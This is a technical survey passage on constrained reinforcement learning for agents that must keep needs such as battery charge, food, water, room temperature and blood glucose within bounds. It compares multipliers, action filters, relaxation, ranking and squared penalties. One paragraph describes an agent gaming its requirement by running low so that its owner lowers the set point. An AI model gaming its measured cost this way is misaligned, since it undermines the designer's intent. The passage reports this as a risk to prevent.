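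Tetteh and Fleming tried stricter constraints on harder tasks, where the hazards move to new places in each episode. The constraints included a budget in the state, CVaR and multipliers that vary by state. None of the 17 policies they compared on PointGoal1 brought the worst tenth of episodes within the limit. As the penalties became stronger, the return fell towards zero, but the worst tenth still averaged more than about 130. They trained each configuration only once.

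Results were much better on speed-limit tasks, where several methods, including ordinary multipliers trained to a lower limit, controlled the worst episodes without losing the return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that controlling the worst episodes depends on how often an agent can have an episode that is both safe and productive. On a button-pressing task, only 7% of their agent's episodes were safe. A battery with a dock nearby is probably more like a speed limit in this respect, since a robot that turns back in time can have a safe and productive shift almost every day.

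Sauté's budget never refills, so once the robot exceeds it, the reward stays at $-n$ whatever the robot does, and the robot has no incentive to charge. This fault matters more for needs than for hazards. A designer could restore the incentive by making the penalty grow with the deviation and continue after death, as with other costs.

### A multiplier for every state

A state-wise constraint requires $h(s_t)\le0$ at every step. For the robot, $h$ could be 20 minus the charge in percent. A single multiplier enforces this poorly because it sets the same price everywhere, which tends to make the agent too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. The alternative is a neural network that gives each state $s$ its own multiplier $\lambda(s)$. The cost in the corresponding constraint looks ahead:

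$$F^\pi(s)=\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1[h(s_t)>0],\qquad s_0=s$$

If the environment and the policy are deterministic, $F^\pi(s)$ is zero exactly when the policy never breaks the bound from $s$.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such a network oscillates more than a single multiplier. Both lag behind the policy, but the network's errors also spread between states. Raising the multiplier next to a hazard also raises it in nearby safe states. When the policy then stops visiting the hazard, the network gets no more data from it and can lose the penalty that kept the policy away. A gradient step on the network's weights also changes the multipliers by different amounts than intended.

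Their method, ALaM, combines a quadratic penalty with ordinary regression:

1. The policy improves while paying an effective price of $[\lambda(s)+\rho F^\pi(s)]_+$, which responds to a violation before the network has changed.
2. Every 200 policy updates, the algorithm computes a target for each sampled state, $\max(0,\lambda(s)+\rho F^\pi(s))$.
3. The network takes five small steps towards these targets, as it would in any prediction task.
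4. If the overall violation exceeds $1/\rho$, the algorithm raises $\rho$ by 1%, up to a maximum of 5.

If $\lambda(s)=1$, $\rho=2$ and $F^\pi(s)=0.3$, the target is 1.6. Fitting an explicit target is steadier than applying gradient ascent to the weights for as long as the violation lasts.

The researchers tested ALaM on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five runs each. It had the best overall combination of return and cost, and its learning curves were much smoother than those of an ordinary multiplier network. PID control and an earlier quadratic-penalty method also reduced oscillation, but often lowered return. When the researchers replaced ALaM's regression with gradient ascent, oscillation increased, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the improvement.

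The learned multipliers also rose over a wider area around an obstacle when the robot was moving faster and needed more room to brake. For a battery, the multiplier should similarly rise as the charge falls and as the dock gets further away.

ALaM as tested doesn't enforce a strict bound. To avoid excessive caution, the researchers allowed $F^\pi(s)$ to reach 0.1, which is roughly a 10% chance of one unsafe step in the near future. They report average episode costs, not those of the worst episodes. Their convergence proof assumes that return is concave in the policy, because they found it hard to extend the usual way to avoid this assumption, working with visit frequencies, to a constraint in every state.

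### The point of no return

A bound on the present state may not be enough to prevent failure. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, point out that a system that has not yet failed may already be unable to avoid failing. The states from which it can still avoid failure forever form the viability kernel. Reachability analysis computes such sets by working backwards from failure.

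Suppose a battery loses 1% of its capacity per step, the charger is 20 steps away and refills the battery at once, and the charge must never fall below 20%. The trip back uses 20 points, so the robot must leave with at least 40%. At a distance of $x$ steps, the state is viable if

$$\text{charge}\ge20+x$$

A step away from the charger uses 1 point and adds 1 to the charge needed, so it reduces the safety margin by 2. Standing still reduces it by 1. A step towards the charger leaves it unchanged. At 20 steps away, the options are:

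| Charge | One step further away | Stay and work for a step | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 41% | Too late to return | Safe | Safe |
| 40% | Too late to return | Too late to return | Arrives with 20% |
| 39% | Too late to return | Too late to return | Arrives with 19% |

A robot that leaves the charger full reaches this place with 80% and can work there for 40 steps. At 39% it is still 19 points above its bound, so it satisfies a constraint that checks only the present charge, even though it can no longer return to the charger without falling below the bound. If the designer allowed five low-battery steps per trip, the robot could leave at 35%. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) generalizes this idea by making the safe set depend on the remaining budget.

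Blahoudek, Novotný and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints*, study almost exactly this problem under the name "consumption Markov decision process". (They also abbreviate it CMDP, but it isn't a constrained Markov decision process in the usual sense.) Each action uses a known amount of a resource, and certain states refill it to capacity. The smallest safe load $m(s)$ outside those states satisfies

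$$m(s)=\min_a\Big[\text{use}(s,a)+\max_{s'}m(s')\Big]$$

where $s'$ ranges over every state that might come next and $m$ is zero at a usable charger. With an empty battery as the bound, this gives 20% for the example. The agent pursues its task while it has enough to spare and turns towards a charger when it doesn't. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and guarantees that the agent never runs out, but it needs a complete list of possible outcomes and the consumption of every action.

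When drain is random, the robot must leave with more charge to guarantee the bound. Suppose each step uses 2 points with probability 10% and 1 point otherwise. To be certain of never falling below 20%, the robot must leave at 60%, enough for every step to use 2 points. If it leaves at 45%, it breaks the bound on about 1.1% of trips, and the chance of making 100 such trips without a violation is only about 32%.

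Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, note that the probability of staying safe forever is typically zero everywhere unless the agent can be made perfectly safe, so it can't rank states or policies. They instead estimate how fast the probability of survival shrinks. After many steps it is approximately

$$\Pr(\text{safe until }t\mid s_0=s)\approx c\,\phi(s)\,\kappa^t$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $\kappa$ is the long-run chance of surviving one more step under the policy, and $\phi(s)$ measures how safe the starting state is. A designer can use this to compare imperfect policies, but it no longer guarantees that the bound will hold.

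### Restricting updates and actions

CPO puts the limit into each policy update. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the policy's parameters, and let $g$ and $b$ be the gradients of return and cost. CPO approximately solves

$$\max_\Delta\;g^\top\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+b^\top\Delta\le d,\qquad \tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta\le\epsilon$$

The matrix $H$ measures how much the action probabilities change, and $\epsilon$ limits that change. If the current cost is 24 and the limit is 25, CPO can only choose an update that should raise the cost by at most 1. If the policy is already too far over its limit, CPO takes a step that only reduces the cost. CPO carries no multiplier from one update to the next, so past violations can't build up and cause an overshoot.

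CPO may not satisfy its constraint because, as Yu and colleagues note, both conditions are local approximations. They also note that the method requires second-order computations. The constraint also applies to expected cost, which is why CPO had such high-cost episodes on Car Goal and PointGoal1.

An action filter works at each step. The policy proposes an action $a$, and the filter carries out the closest action that keeps the state viable:

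$$\arg\min_{a'}\lVert a'-a\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (s,a')\in Q_V$$

$Q_V$ contains every state-action pair that leads back into the viability kernel. For the battery, the filter would block a further step outwards at 41% and force a return at 40%. With the right $Q_V$, the agent never breaks the bound, even when its policy is untrained. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, the related shield it describes also preserves the best constrained policy if the safety dynamics are known.

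Computing $Q_V$ usually requires an accurate model and becomes very slow when the state has many dimensions. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that learns an approximate filter without a given model or a known set of safe states. This makes filters usable on larger systems, but a filter learned from scratch can't reliably block the agent's first unsafe actions.

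| Approach | Return given up | Needed in advance | Violations while learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR constraint | About 7% on Car Goal, nearly all on PointGoal1 | A cost signal, plus enough episodes to measure the tail | Yes |
| Sauté | About 3% on Car Goal | A cost signal and a budget for each episode | Yes |
| ALaM | Less than comparable methods in its own tests | A cost signal for each state | Yes, though fewer than an ordinary multiplier network |
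| CPO | None on Car Goal, where its tail stayed unsafe | A cost signal, and a feasible policy to start from if early safety matters | Yes |
| Exact action filter | Only what the bound itself requires | The viable actions in every state | None |

The Car Goal figures compare each method with the ordinary multiplier. For a battery with a known drain and a mapped charger, a filter seems the best choice, because the designer can compute when the agent must head back to the charger. The other methods make more sense when nobody can write down the dynamics and the agent can survive some mistakes.

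### Harm that the agent must discover

The methods that learn from a cost signal have to incur a cost before they can learn to avoid it. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, analyse the simplest case, in which each unsafe action $a$ does harm with probability $\mu_a$ and the agent never repeats an action that has harmed it. The expected number of times that it takes an unsafe action is at most

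$$\sum_a\frac1{\mu_a}$$

With three poisonous foods that each cause illness one time in ten, the agent eats about 30 bad meals and falls ill three times before ruling them all out. This is a good result if the agent recovers each time, but if one poisoning is fatal, the agent dies before it can use what it has learned.

Better exploration can reduce failures. Massiani and colleagues show that an agent only needs to rule out the unsafe actions that its own policy would otherwise prefer. Their simulated hovering craft learned a nearly safe policy from 196 steps, even though its estimate of the viable set was 43% too small. The craft still failed four times, even with a cautious initial estimate.

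*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a more general theorem about agents that are guaranteed to end up acting optimally in any environment from a broad class. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, so every event, including its own destruction, eventually either happens or becomes impossible for it to bring about. The zero-violation theorems for constrained learning avoid this problem by assuming that the agent starts with a policy known to be safe.

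Many needs give warning before they become fatal, unlike hidden hazards such as a poison that takes hours to act. A robot can measure its battery's drain on short trips near the charger and work out when to turn back without ever running flat. But it must know beforehand that an empty battery is fatal, and its estimate may be wrong in new conditions. Suppose it is 20 steps from the charger with 50% charge and goes five steps farther away, into a cold aisle where each step uses 3 points of charge instead of the usual 1. It expects to return with 20% but reaches the charger with nothing. If it checks its charge after the first cold step and turns round, it returns with 24%.

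## Several needs and bounds that cannot all be met

A robot that only needs to keep its battery charged can do so by returning to its charger early enough. A robot with several needs may easily meet any one of them but be unable to meet them all. Primal-dual learning handles such conflicts badly because it keeps raising the penalty for every unmet need.

### One multiplier per need

With $K$ needs, each cost gets its own multiplier:

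$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k\big(J_{C_k}(\pi)-d_k\big)$$

The policy trains on the reward $R-\sum_k\lambda_kC_k$, and after each round every multiplier rises or falls with the violation of its own need.

Suppose an agent works, eats or drinks at each step, and each step of work gives a reward of 1. The agent must get food in at least 20% of steps and water in at least 20%. Drinking always succeeds, but eating succeeds only half the time. The best policy is therefore to eat 40% of the time, drink 20% and work 40%. The Lagrange multiplier is 2 for food and 1 for water, because an extra meal takes two steps away from work on average and an extra drink takes one. Loosening the food requirement by one percentage point therefore frees twice as much time for work as loosening the water requirement by the same amount.

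If every attempt to eat also supplied a drink, the agent would get water in 40% of steps without trying. The water requirement would be slack, so its Lagrange multiplier would fall to zero and the agent would stop making separate trips to drink.

Each need also adds settings to tune, as *LOCU* (2026) notes in its review of primal-dual methods. Even compatible needs can be hard to learn together. Roy and colleagues trained video-game agents that met each of five constraints when it was the only one. With all five at once, the agent met them but failed at its task, because it settled on a trivial behaviour that was hard to leave without breaking a constraint. They solved this by adding a sixth constraint, that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes.

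### When food and water compete for time

Now suppose that eating always succeeds, but food and water each require at least 60% of the agent's time. In CMDP terms, the cost for food is 1 in every step without eating, with a limit of 0.4 per step, and likewise for water. If the agent spends shares $p_F$ and $p_W$ of its time eating and drinking, the updates are

$$\lambda_F\leftarrow\big(\lambda_F+\eta(0.6-p_F)\big)_+,\qquad \lambda_W\leftarrow\big(\lambda_W+\eta(0.6-p_W)\big)_+$$

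The two shares can't add up to more than 1, so the sum of the multipliers rises by at least $0.2\eta$ per update, whatever the agent does. With $\eta=0.1$, and an agent that takes the most valuable action and eats when food and water tie, training goes as follows:

| Updates so far | Food multiplier | Water multiplier | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Work |
| 17 | 1.02 | 1.02 | Eat |
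| 18 | 0.98 | 1.08 | Drink |
| 19 | 1.04 | 1.04 | Eat |
| 1,000 | 10.80 | 10.90 | Drink |
| 10,000 | 100.80 | 100.90 | Drink |

The agent stops working once either multiplier exceeds 1. It never resumes, because the sum of the multipliers has passed 2 and keeps growing, so at least one of them is always above 1. From then on the agent spends half its time eating and half drinking, and both needs stay 10 points short.

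The last policy is even worse than this average, since it only eats or only drinks. Updating the multipliers after deployment, as *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also does, would keep the agent from dying of thirst, but the agent still wouldn't have enough time to meet all its needs.

The usual guarantees don't apply to this problem because it isn't strictly feasible. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) states that, with several needs, strict feasibility requires a single policy that satisfies every constraint with some margin. Testing the needs separately would miss the conflict, because an agent can spend 60% of its time on either one. A designer should instead train a policy to minimize the total violation and check whether it reaches zero. The growth of the multipliers also measures the size of the conflict. In the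 example, their sum grows by 0.02 per update. Dividing by $\eta$ gives 0.2, so the requirements must come down by a total of 20 percentage points.

Diverging multipliers can also make a neural network's training fail. Roy and colleagues gave an agent the impossible requirement of never touching the ground, then replaced it with a feasible one after 7.5 million of 10 million steps. The multiplier grew so large that the critic's errors diverged and performance collapsed. Even without a collapse, recovery is slow. If the designer of the eating and drinking agent lowers both requirements to 30% after 1,000 updates, the sum of the multipliers falls by only 0.04 per update, and the agent needs nearly 500 more updates before it works again.

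### What a cap on the multiplier does

Many implementations cap each multiplier to prevent this growth, as *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. With both caps at 5, the agent still alternates between eating and drinking and never works. With both caps at 0.9, it works all the time and dies. The multipliers stop climbing in both cases, so the algorithm appears from the training curves to have converged. A multiplier that stays at its cap while its need remains unmet is a sign of this problem.

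Roy and colleagues instead rescale the multipliers so that they and the task weight add up to 1. This prevented the collapse in their experiment, but the task weight still shrinks towards zero if a need stays unmet.

Capping a multiplier at $c$ amounts to charging $c$ for each unit of excess cost:

$$\min_{0\le\lambda\le c}\big[J_R-\lambda(J_C-d)\big]=J_R-c\,(J_C-d)_+$$

The caps therefore determine which need the agent sacrifices. If food has a cap of 5 and water a cap of 4, the agent eats 60% of the time and drinks 40%. If the cap for water is 0.5, it eats 60% of the time, works 40% and never drinks. A designer who picks caps only to keep training stable unknowingly chooses which need the agent sacrifices.

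### Relaxing the limits at a cost

Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make the choice explicit. They build on *Resilient Constrained Learning*, which relaxes the requirements of a machine learning system during training according to how much they affect its main task. In the notation used here, the agent chooses a relaxation $\xi_k$ for each limit and pays a cost $h(\xi)$ for it:

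$$\max_{\pi,\;\xi\ge0}\;J_R(\pi)-h(\xi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_k}(\pi)\le d_k+\xi_k$$

Each round of training includes an extra step in which the algorithm compares each need's multiplier with the added penalty for relaxing its limit slightly further. The algorithm relaxes the limit if the multiplier is higher and tightens it if the multiplier is lower, so the multiplier can settle where the two are equal. The convergence proofs require only that some relaxed version of the limits be strictly feasible.

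For the agent that needs 60% each of food and water, let the cost be $\alpha(\xi_F^2+\xi_W^2)$. The best policy depends on $\alpha$:

| $\alpha$ | Eating | Drinking | Working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 2 | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| 4 | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 5 or more | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Ding, Huan and Ribeiro tested a very similar conflict. A robot on a 10-by-10 grid had to maximize its time in one area while spending at least 70% of its discounted time in a second area and at least 75% in a third. The robot learned to ignore the main area unless these minimums could be relaxed, in which case it divided its time between all three areas and earned more reward. On a separate small random problem, the simpler of their two algorithms oscillated when the penalty for relaxing the constraints was small, while an optimistic version converged.

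A squared cost also loosens limits that the agent could meet. If food and water each require only 30% of the agent's time, it can meet both needs and still work 40% of the time. But with $\alpha=2$ it eats 5%, drinks 5% and works 90%, because the first few percentage points of relaxation add almost nothing to the cost. A cost proportional to the relaxation avoids this if its rate is above the true multiplier, and is equivalent to capping the multiplier. In both cases, the designer has to choose an exchange rate between needs and work, which the constraint was meant to make unnecessary.

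### Ranking the needs

Another approach is to put the needs in strict order. *Augmented Lagrangian methods for infeasible convex optimization problems and diverging proximal-point algorithms* (Andrews, Carpentier and Taylor, 2025) shows that when constraints conflict, the solutions of a method with a quadratic penalty approach those of the "closest feasible problem" under mild conditions. This problem first minimizes the sum of squared violations and only then considers the objective. In the example, the agent would spend half its time eating, half drinking and none working. The theorem covers convex problems, so it could apply to the occupation measure of a CMDP but not directly to the weights of a neural network.

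*Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) extends this to two ranks of constraint. The penalty on the lower rank shrinks relative to that on the higher one. If the higher constraint is feasible, the method satisfies it, then minimizes the violation of the lower constraint, and finally improves the objective.

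The method was tested on a simulated car that learned from imperfect demonstrations. The car had to brake for pedestrians and keep its acceleration below a bound, which ruled out the hardest braking. When the pedestrian constraint ranked first, the car had no collisions. It collided in 14% of cases when the two constraints ranked equally and in 31% when it had only the acceleration bound, compared with 18% for the demonstrations. This is imitation learning on a toy problem, but the two constraints conflict in the same way as the needs for food and water.

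Some evidence also comes from reinforcement learning. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) ranks avoiding a wall above a drone's other constraints. Its method managed the constraints together, while PPO-Lagrangian, which cannot rank them, hit the wall.

Ranking water above food would make the eating and drinking agent drink 60% of the time and eat 40%. This is sensible if thirst kills sooner than hunger. But under a strict ranking, any improvement in a higher need outweighs any loss in a lower one, and the task comes last. If a faulty sensor makes the water requirement unreachable, the agent will drink all the time and starve.

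### Recursive constraints

A learner can switch endlessly between policies even when its constraint is feasible. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 workshop paper by Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, gives an example without multipliers. An agent starts between a failure state on its left and a second position on its right. Each move from the starting position goes the intended way with probability 70%. From the second position, the agent reaches a goal with probability 30% and otherwise returns to the start. Every step carries a penalty of 1, which favors ending the episode quickly by going left, but the agent's probability of failure may be at most 85%.

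If the agent always goes right, it fails 59% of the time. Going left once and right after that raises the failure rate to 82%, which seems to be within the limit, so the learner switches to going left. But going left every time raises it to 89%, which breaks the limit, so the learner switches back and the cycle repeats. A robot could make the same mistake by putting off charging for one more delivery, assuming it will charge after that one.

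Lee and colleagues keep an action forbidden once it has failed the check, so the agent settles on going right. Early estimates can be wrong, so their full algorithm doesn't carry constraints over from the start of training. It computes the risk for each horizon from one step up to $N$ steps and allows an action only if it passes at every horizon. In a grid world with a cliff, an ordinary learner kept switching and often misclassified unsafe policies as safe, while the new method was stable and stayed within the limit.

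The drawbacks are that the method is cautious and needs a model of the environment. It searches for a deterministic policy, partly because such policies are easier to explain, but a randomized policy that goes left about 82% of the time would meet the 85% limit exactly and finish sooner. Recursive constraints also don't resolve conflicts between needs. When no action meets the constraints, the method picks the one with the lowest risk of failure, so a designer with two needs would still have to decide how to compare their risks.

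### Squared deviations and diminishing returns

AI safety researcher Roland Pihlakas, who has built benchmark environments for homeostatic agents with Joel Pyykkö, would avoid strict limits in most cases. He argues that AI systems should pursue many objectives, each with a target range, and treat too much of something as harmful in itself. Such an agent has little to gain from extreme measures, can stop once it meets its targets, and should be easier to correct because each change matters less to it.

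A common objection is that an agent with modest goals could still build a helper that pursues them relentlessly. Pihlakas replies that the helper's side effects would count against the agent's other objectives, and that homeostasis is necessary but not sufficient for safety.

Pihlakas compares homeostatic objectives to constraints because an agent usually can't satisfy them in advance. A person can't store up a week's sleep the way they can save money for next year. The agent has to meet these objectives reasonably well at all times, which is closer to a state-wise constraint than to a limit on an average. Pihlakas nevertheless doubts that a strict order is necessary. The alternative is to penalize squared deviations and give open-ended goals diminishing returns, often logarithmic. The agent can then trade small deviations against the task, while large ones act almost like broken constraints.

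The eating and drinking agent gives a simple test of this idea. Let $w$ be the share of time it works, $R$ the reward for work, and $\xi_F$ and $\xi_W$ its shortfalls below 60%. One version of the proposal is to maximize

$$\ln(1+Rw)-10\,(\xi_F^2+\xi_W^2)$$

The table compares this with uncapped multipliers and with the same penalty on an ordinary, linear task reward.

| Reward for work | Uncapped multipliers, eventually | Squared penalty, linear reward | Squared penalty, logarithmic reward |
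|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% on each need, no work | 50% on each need, no work | 50% on each need, no work |
| 10 | 50% on each need, no work | 10% on each need, 80% work | 41% on each need, 17% work |
| 100 | 50% on each need, no work | All work | 39% on each need, 23% work |

Diminishing returns are essential for withstanding large task rewards. With a linear reward, the agent stops eating and drinking if the task is valuable enough. With a logarithmic reward, even an unlimited task reward leaves about 38% for each need. But when the needs are compatible, the constraint protects them better than the logarithm does. If each requires 30%, multipliers can hold both at 30% however valuable the work is, while the logarithmic agent with $R=100$ spends only 21% on each.

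When the needs conflict, Pihlakas's approach has a clear advantage because the agent always has a best compromise and no multiplier diverges. Uncapped multipliers grow until any reduction in the violation outweighs any amount of work, which in effect imposes the strict order that Pihlakas warns against. Compromise is still wrong when the agent can survive by fully meeting one need but not by half-meeting two. Pihlakas acknowledges that some conflicts require a choice between objectives.

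The designer also has to choose different numbers for the two approaches. A constraint needs only a limit, because training finds the Lagrange multiplier. A squared penalty needs a target, a weight for each need and a scale for the task, and the weights must make a degree of temperature comparable with a unit of glucose. Dividing each deviation by its tolerance helps, but it doesn't determine how much work a deviation is worth. Once limits conflict, the constrained approach needs similar numbers, either as caps or as relaxation costs. The squared relaxation cost used by Ding, Huan and Ribeiro is itself a squared penalty on the amount by which average cost exceeds its limit.

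A designer can reasonably use constraints for needs already checked to be jointly feasible, with a steep penalty for relaxing them in case conditions change, and squared deviations for softer preferences within those limits. Both methods need reachable targets because, as Pihlakas notes, an agent may damage its other objectives while pursuing a target it can't reach.

### When set points drift

Set points can change. A fever raises the temperature that a body maintains, and an owner may ask a robot to keep more charge in reserve during a storm. A policy that can't observe the current set point has to learn new behaviour after every change, whereas one that receives it as an input, and was trained with varying set points, can respond immediately.

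The bound on average violation still holds when the limit drifts, because its derivation allows the limit to change at every update. But good periods can cancel bad ones in the average. Suppose an agent needs to eat 20% of the time in summer and 40% in winter. Eating 30% of the time all year meets the average requirement but leaves the agent hungry all winter. A faster multiplier follows the seasons more closely, but a high gain can cause oscillations. Separate limits for summer and winter would prevent the cancellation.

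*Provably Efficient Primal-dual Reinforcement Learning For Cmdps With Non-stationary Objectives And Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2022) studies primal-dual learning when rewards, constraints and transition probabilities all change. The changes may take any form, as long as their total stays within budgets known in advance. A designer may know such a budget for seasonal changes, but probably not for changes in an ageing battery or an owner's wishes.

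Drift can also make compatible needs conflict for a while. The multipliers rise during the conflict and keep the agent from working long after the conflict ends, as they did for nearly 500 updates in the earlier example. A relaxation cost or a deliberate cap on the multipliers limits this delay.

An agent that can influence its own set point can meet its need more easily by changing the set point. For example, if a robot's owner lowers the required charge when the robot often runs low, training may favour running low because the lower requirement reduces the measured cost. The designer can prevent this by calculating the cost from a set point that the agent's actions can't affect.

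## Tests on variables that have a set point

Room temperature, blood glucose and battery charge are closer to homeostatic needs than the hazards of Safety-Gymnasium, because each should stay within a range and drifts out of it if the controller does nothing. In the most direct test so far, which comes from building control, a learned multiplier eventually kept the temperature in range far better than a fixed weight did, but only after long violations during training. Most of the evidence comes from simulation.

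### One building task, three kinds of training

In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) trained the same neural network with PPO in three ways. Every five minutes, the network sets the airflow and heating for each zone of a simulated building. Its task is to reduce energy use and carbon emissions while keeping every zone within its comfort band. The cost is occupants' estimated loss of productivity. It grows in proportion to how far the temperature is outside the band, up to 5 degrees, and faster beyond that.

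The first learner used the fixed weights of a public competition, 0.6 for comfort and 0.2 each for energy and carbon. The second scaled the comfort term by a learned multiplier that started at 1 and rose whenever the weighted comfort loss exceeded a limit of 0.0003 per step. The third used a projection, an action filter that uses a simple heat model to predict which actions will keep a zone in its band.

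The table gives the weighted comfort loss in thousandths per step, so the multiplier's limit is 0.3 in these units. Chen and colleagues measured the loss over seven days in four combinations of building and climate not used in training.

| Training steps | Fixed weight | Learned multiplier | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 21.9 | 21.3 | 0.14 |
| 150,000 | 11.3 | 8.7 | 0.12 |
| 400,000 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.10 |
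| 1.2 million | 10.1 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| 3 million | 21.2 | 1.6 | 0.13 |

By the end, the comfort loss with the multiplier was about one-thirteenth of the loss with the fixed weight. The multiplier also had the lowest total loss of the three, which includes energy and carbon. But its average was above its limit at every point in the table, and more than five times the limit at the end. The projection's results show that a limit of 0.3 was achievable in these buildings.

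The multiplier adds up each excess, so its rise measures the size of the violations during training. In the two long runs it rose from 1 to 50 and 61, with a step size of 20 and about 650 updates, so the average excess was about 0.0038 in one run and 0.0046 in the other, or 13 and 15 times the limit. Over the first 400,000 steps, the average excess was between 35 and 56 times the limit. The three million steps correspond to about 28 years in one building, so nobody would want to train this way in an occupied building.

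It isn't clear that the multiplier helped by finding the right comfort weight. Using a controller that plans with a model, Chen and colleagues estimated that the competition's fixed weight was already about four times what was needed to meet the requirement. The needed weight would be about 0.26 on the multiplier's scale, and the multiplier ended training near 200 times that. They suspect that the fixed weight failed because all zones share one reward, which hides the effect of each zone's violation, and that a large multiplier makes this effect easier to learn from. If so, a fixed weight of 50 might have worked just as well. The experiment didn't test one, so it doesn't separate the benefit of adapting the weight from the benefit of using a large one.

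The projection kept comfort losses low from the first evaluation, but its total loss rose from 0.040 at 1.2 million steps to 0.057 at 3 million. All of the increase came from energy and carbon. Chen and colleagues haven't identified the cause. PPO may be giving credit to the action the network proposed, although the building received the corrected one. If so, a filter that protects a need can still interfere with learning the task.

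The planning controller also provides the best evidence that weights transfer badly. On the 30 training scenarios, the best weight did 0.2% better than a hard bound on the predicted temperature. On 48 new buildings, the same weight did 3.9% worse than the hard bound on average, and 11.6% worse in Phoenix. A weight about a third as large was 7.5% worse than the hard bound in training and 379% worse on the new buildings. The right weight on comfort depends on the building and the climate, whereas the bound stays the same.

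This controller did far better than any of the learned policies. Its loss on the competition's hidden test buildings was 0.012, compared with 0.035 for the policy trained with a multiplier. When a designer has a usable model of how the variable drifts, planning with that model may be better than any of the three kinds of training.

### A limit of zero in a heated house

*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated house in Brussels with a heat pump and no cooling. The comfort band is centred on 22.5 °C and is narrower when the family is at home. The cost is the number of degrees outside the band, and the limit on its discounted total is zero. The multiplier can't exceed 100.

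The tests added a multiplier to two standard algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and DDPG, which both reuse old experience. These versions were compared with the same algorithms at twelve fixed weights from 0.02 to 2 and at a weight of 100. The table gives averages over 14-day test periods, with five training runs for each learner. A degree-hour is one degree outside the band for one hour.

| Controller | Energy (kWh per m²) | Violation (degree-hours) |
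|---|---|---|
| Conventional feedback controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| SAC, weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| SAC, learned multiplier | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| SAC, weight 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
| DDPG, weight 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| DDPG, learned multiplier | 2.76 | 12.7 |
| DDPG, weight 100 | 2.83 | 5.2 |
| Planning with a model, very large weight | 2.30 | 4.3 |

The learned controllers in the table all have small violations. Even 12.7 degree-hours over two weeks averages only 0.04 degrees. But no policy can meet a limit of zero, because some episodes start outside the band. The multiplier therefore rose to its cap in all ten runs, as theory predicts for infeasible limits, so the designer's choice of cap determined the final weight.

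Learning the multiplier worked worse here than fixing the weight at 100 from the start, at least for DDPG. The two versions used similar amounts of energy, but the one with a learned multiplier had more than twice the violation. Tuning may explain part of this difference. Liebeskind and colleagues tuned the learners with a multiplier to use the least energy while violating the band no more than the conventional controller did, which allowed far more violation than the stated limit. They tuned the learners with a fixed weight on a score that penalized every violation at a weight of 100.

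At the other extreme, a very low weight makes it optimal never to heat the house. The violation is then 2,390 degree-hours, or an average of about 7 degrees. Between weights of 0.05 and 0.4, avoiding one degree-hour takes at most about 0.6 kWh for the whole house. Moving from SAC with a weight of 2 to SAC with a multiplier takes about 25 kWh for each degree-hour avoided. A small positive limit would let the designer stop before the energy needed per degree-hour rises this far, and the multiplier could settle. The researchers mention this option but treat it as a different requirement from keeping within the band at every step.

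Fixed weights remain common in building control. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 reinforcement learning studies that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026), for example, gives a fixed weight to how far the temperature is outside a band from 20 to 26 °C.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live trials, published in 2022, of BCOOLER, a learning controller for cooling systems that does not use a multiplier. BCOOLER learns from logged operation to predict energy use and each constrained sensor reading, then searches for an action that saves energy within the limits. In two commercial buildings, it alternated daily with the existing controller so that both faced similar weather. It saved 9% and 13% of the cooling plants'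 energy and met the comfort constraints about as often as the existing controller. These results are encouraging for constraints based on predictions, but they provide little evidence about primal-dual learning.

### Blood glucose in virtual patients

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained eight constrained algorithms, including PPO-Lagrangian, to manage diabetes in simulated patients. Every five minutes, the agent can recommend insulin or a meal. Glucose should stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and the cost function penalizes low glucose more heavily than high glucose. A steady level of 50, 20 below the range, has a cost of about 1.19 per step, compared with 0.14 for a steady level of 200, 20 above it.

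The limit is a total cost of 100 over a simulated day, which is surprisingly loose. A day has 288 steps, so the limit allows about 0.35 per step, the cost of a steady glucose level of nearly 230. A patient could spend the entire day above the healthy range and still meet the limit. The constraint may have been slack for a policy that does much better than this.

The reward also concerns glucose. It mainly measures how much an action reduces the predicted risk over the next two hours, compared with doing nothing, so it resembles drive reduction. The agent has no separate task that could lead it to neglect glucose. The experiment also lacks a fixed-weight baseline, so it can't show whether the multiplier helped.

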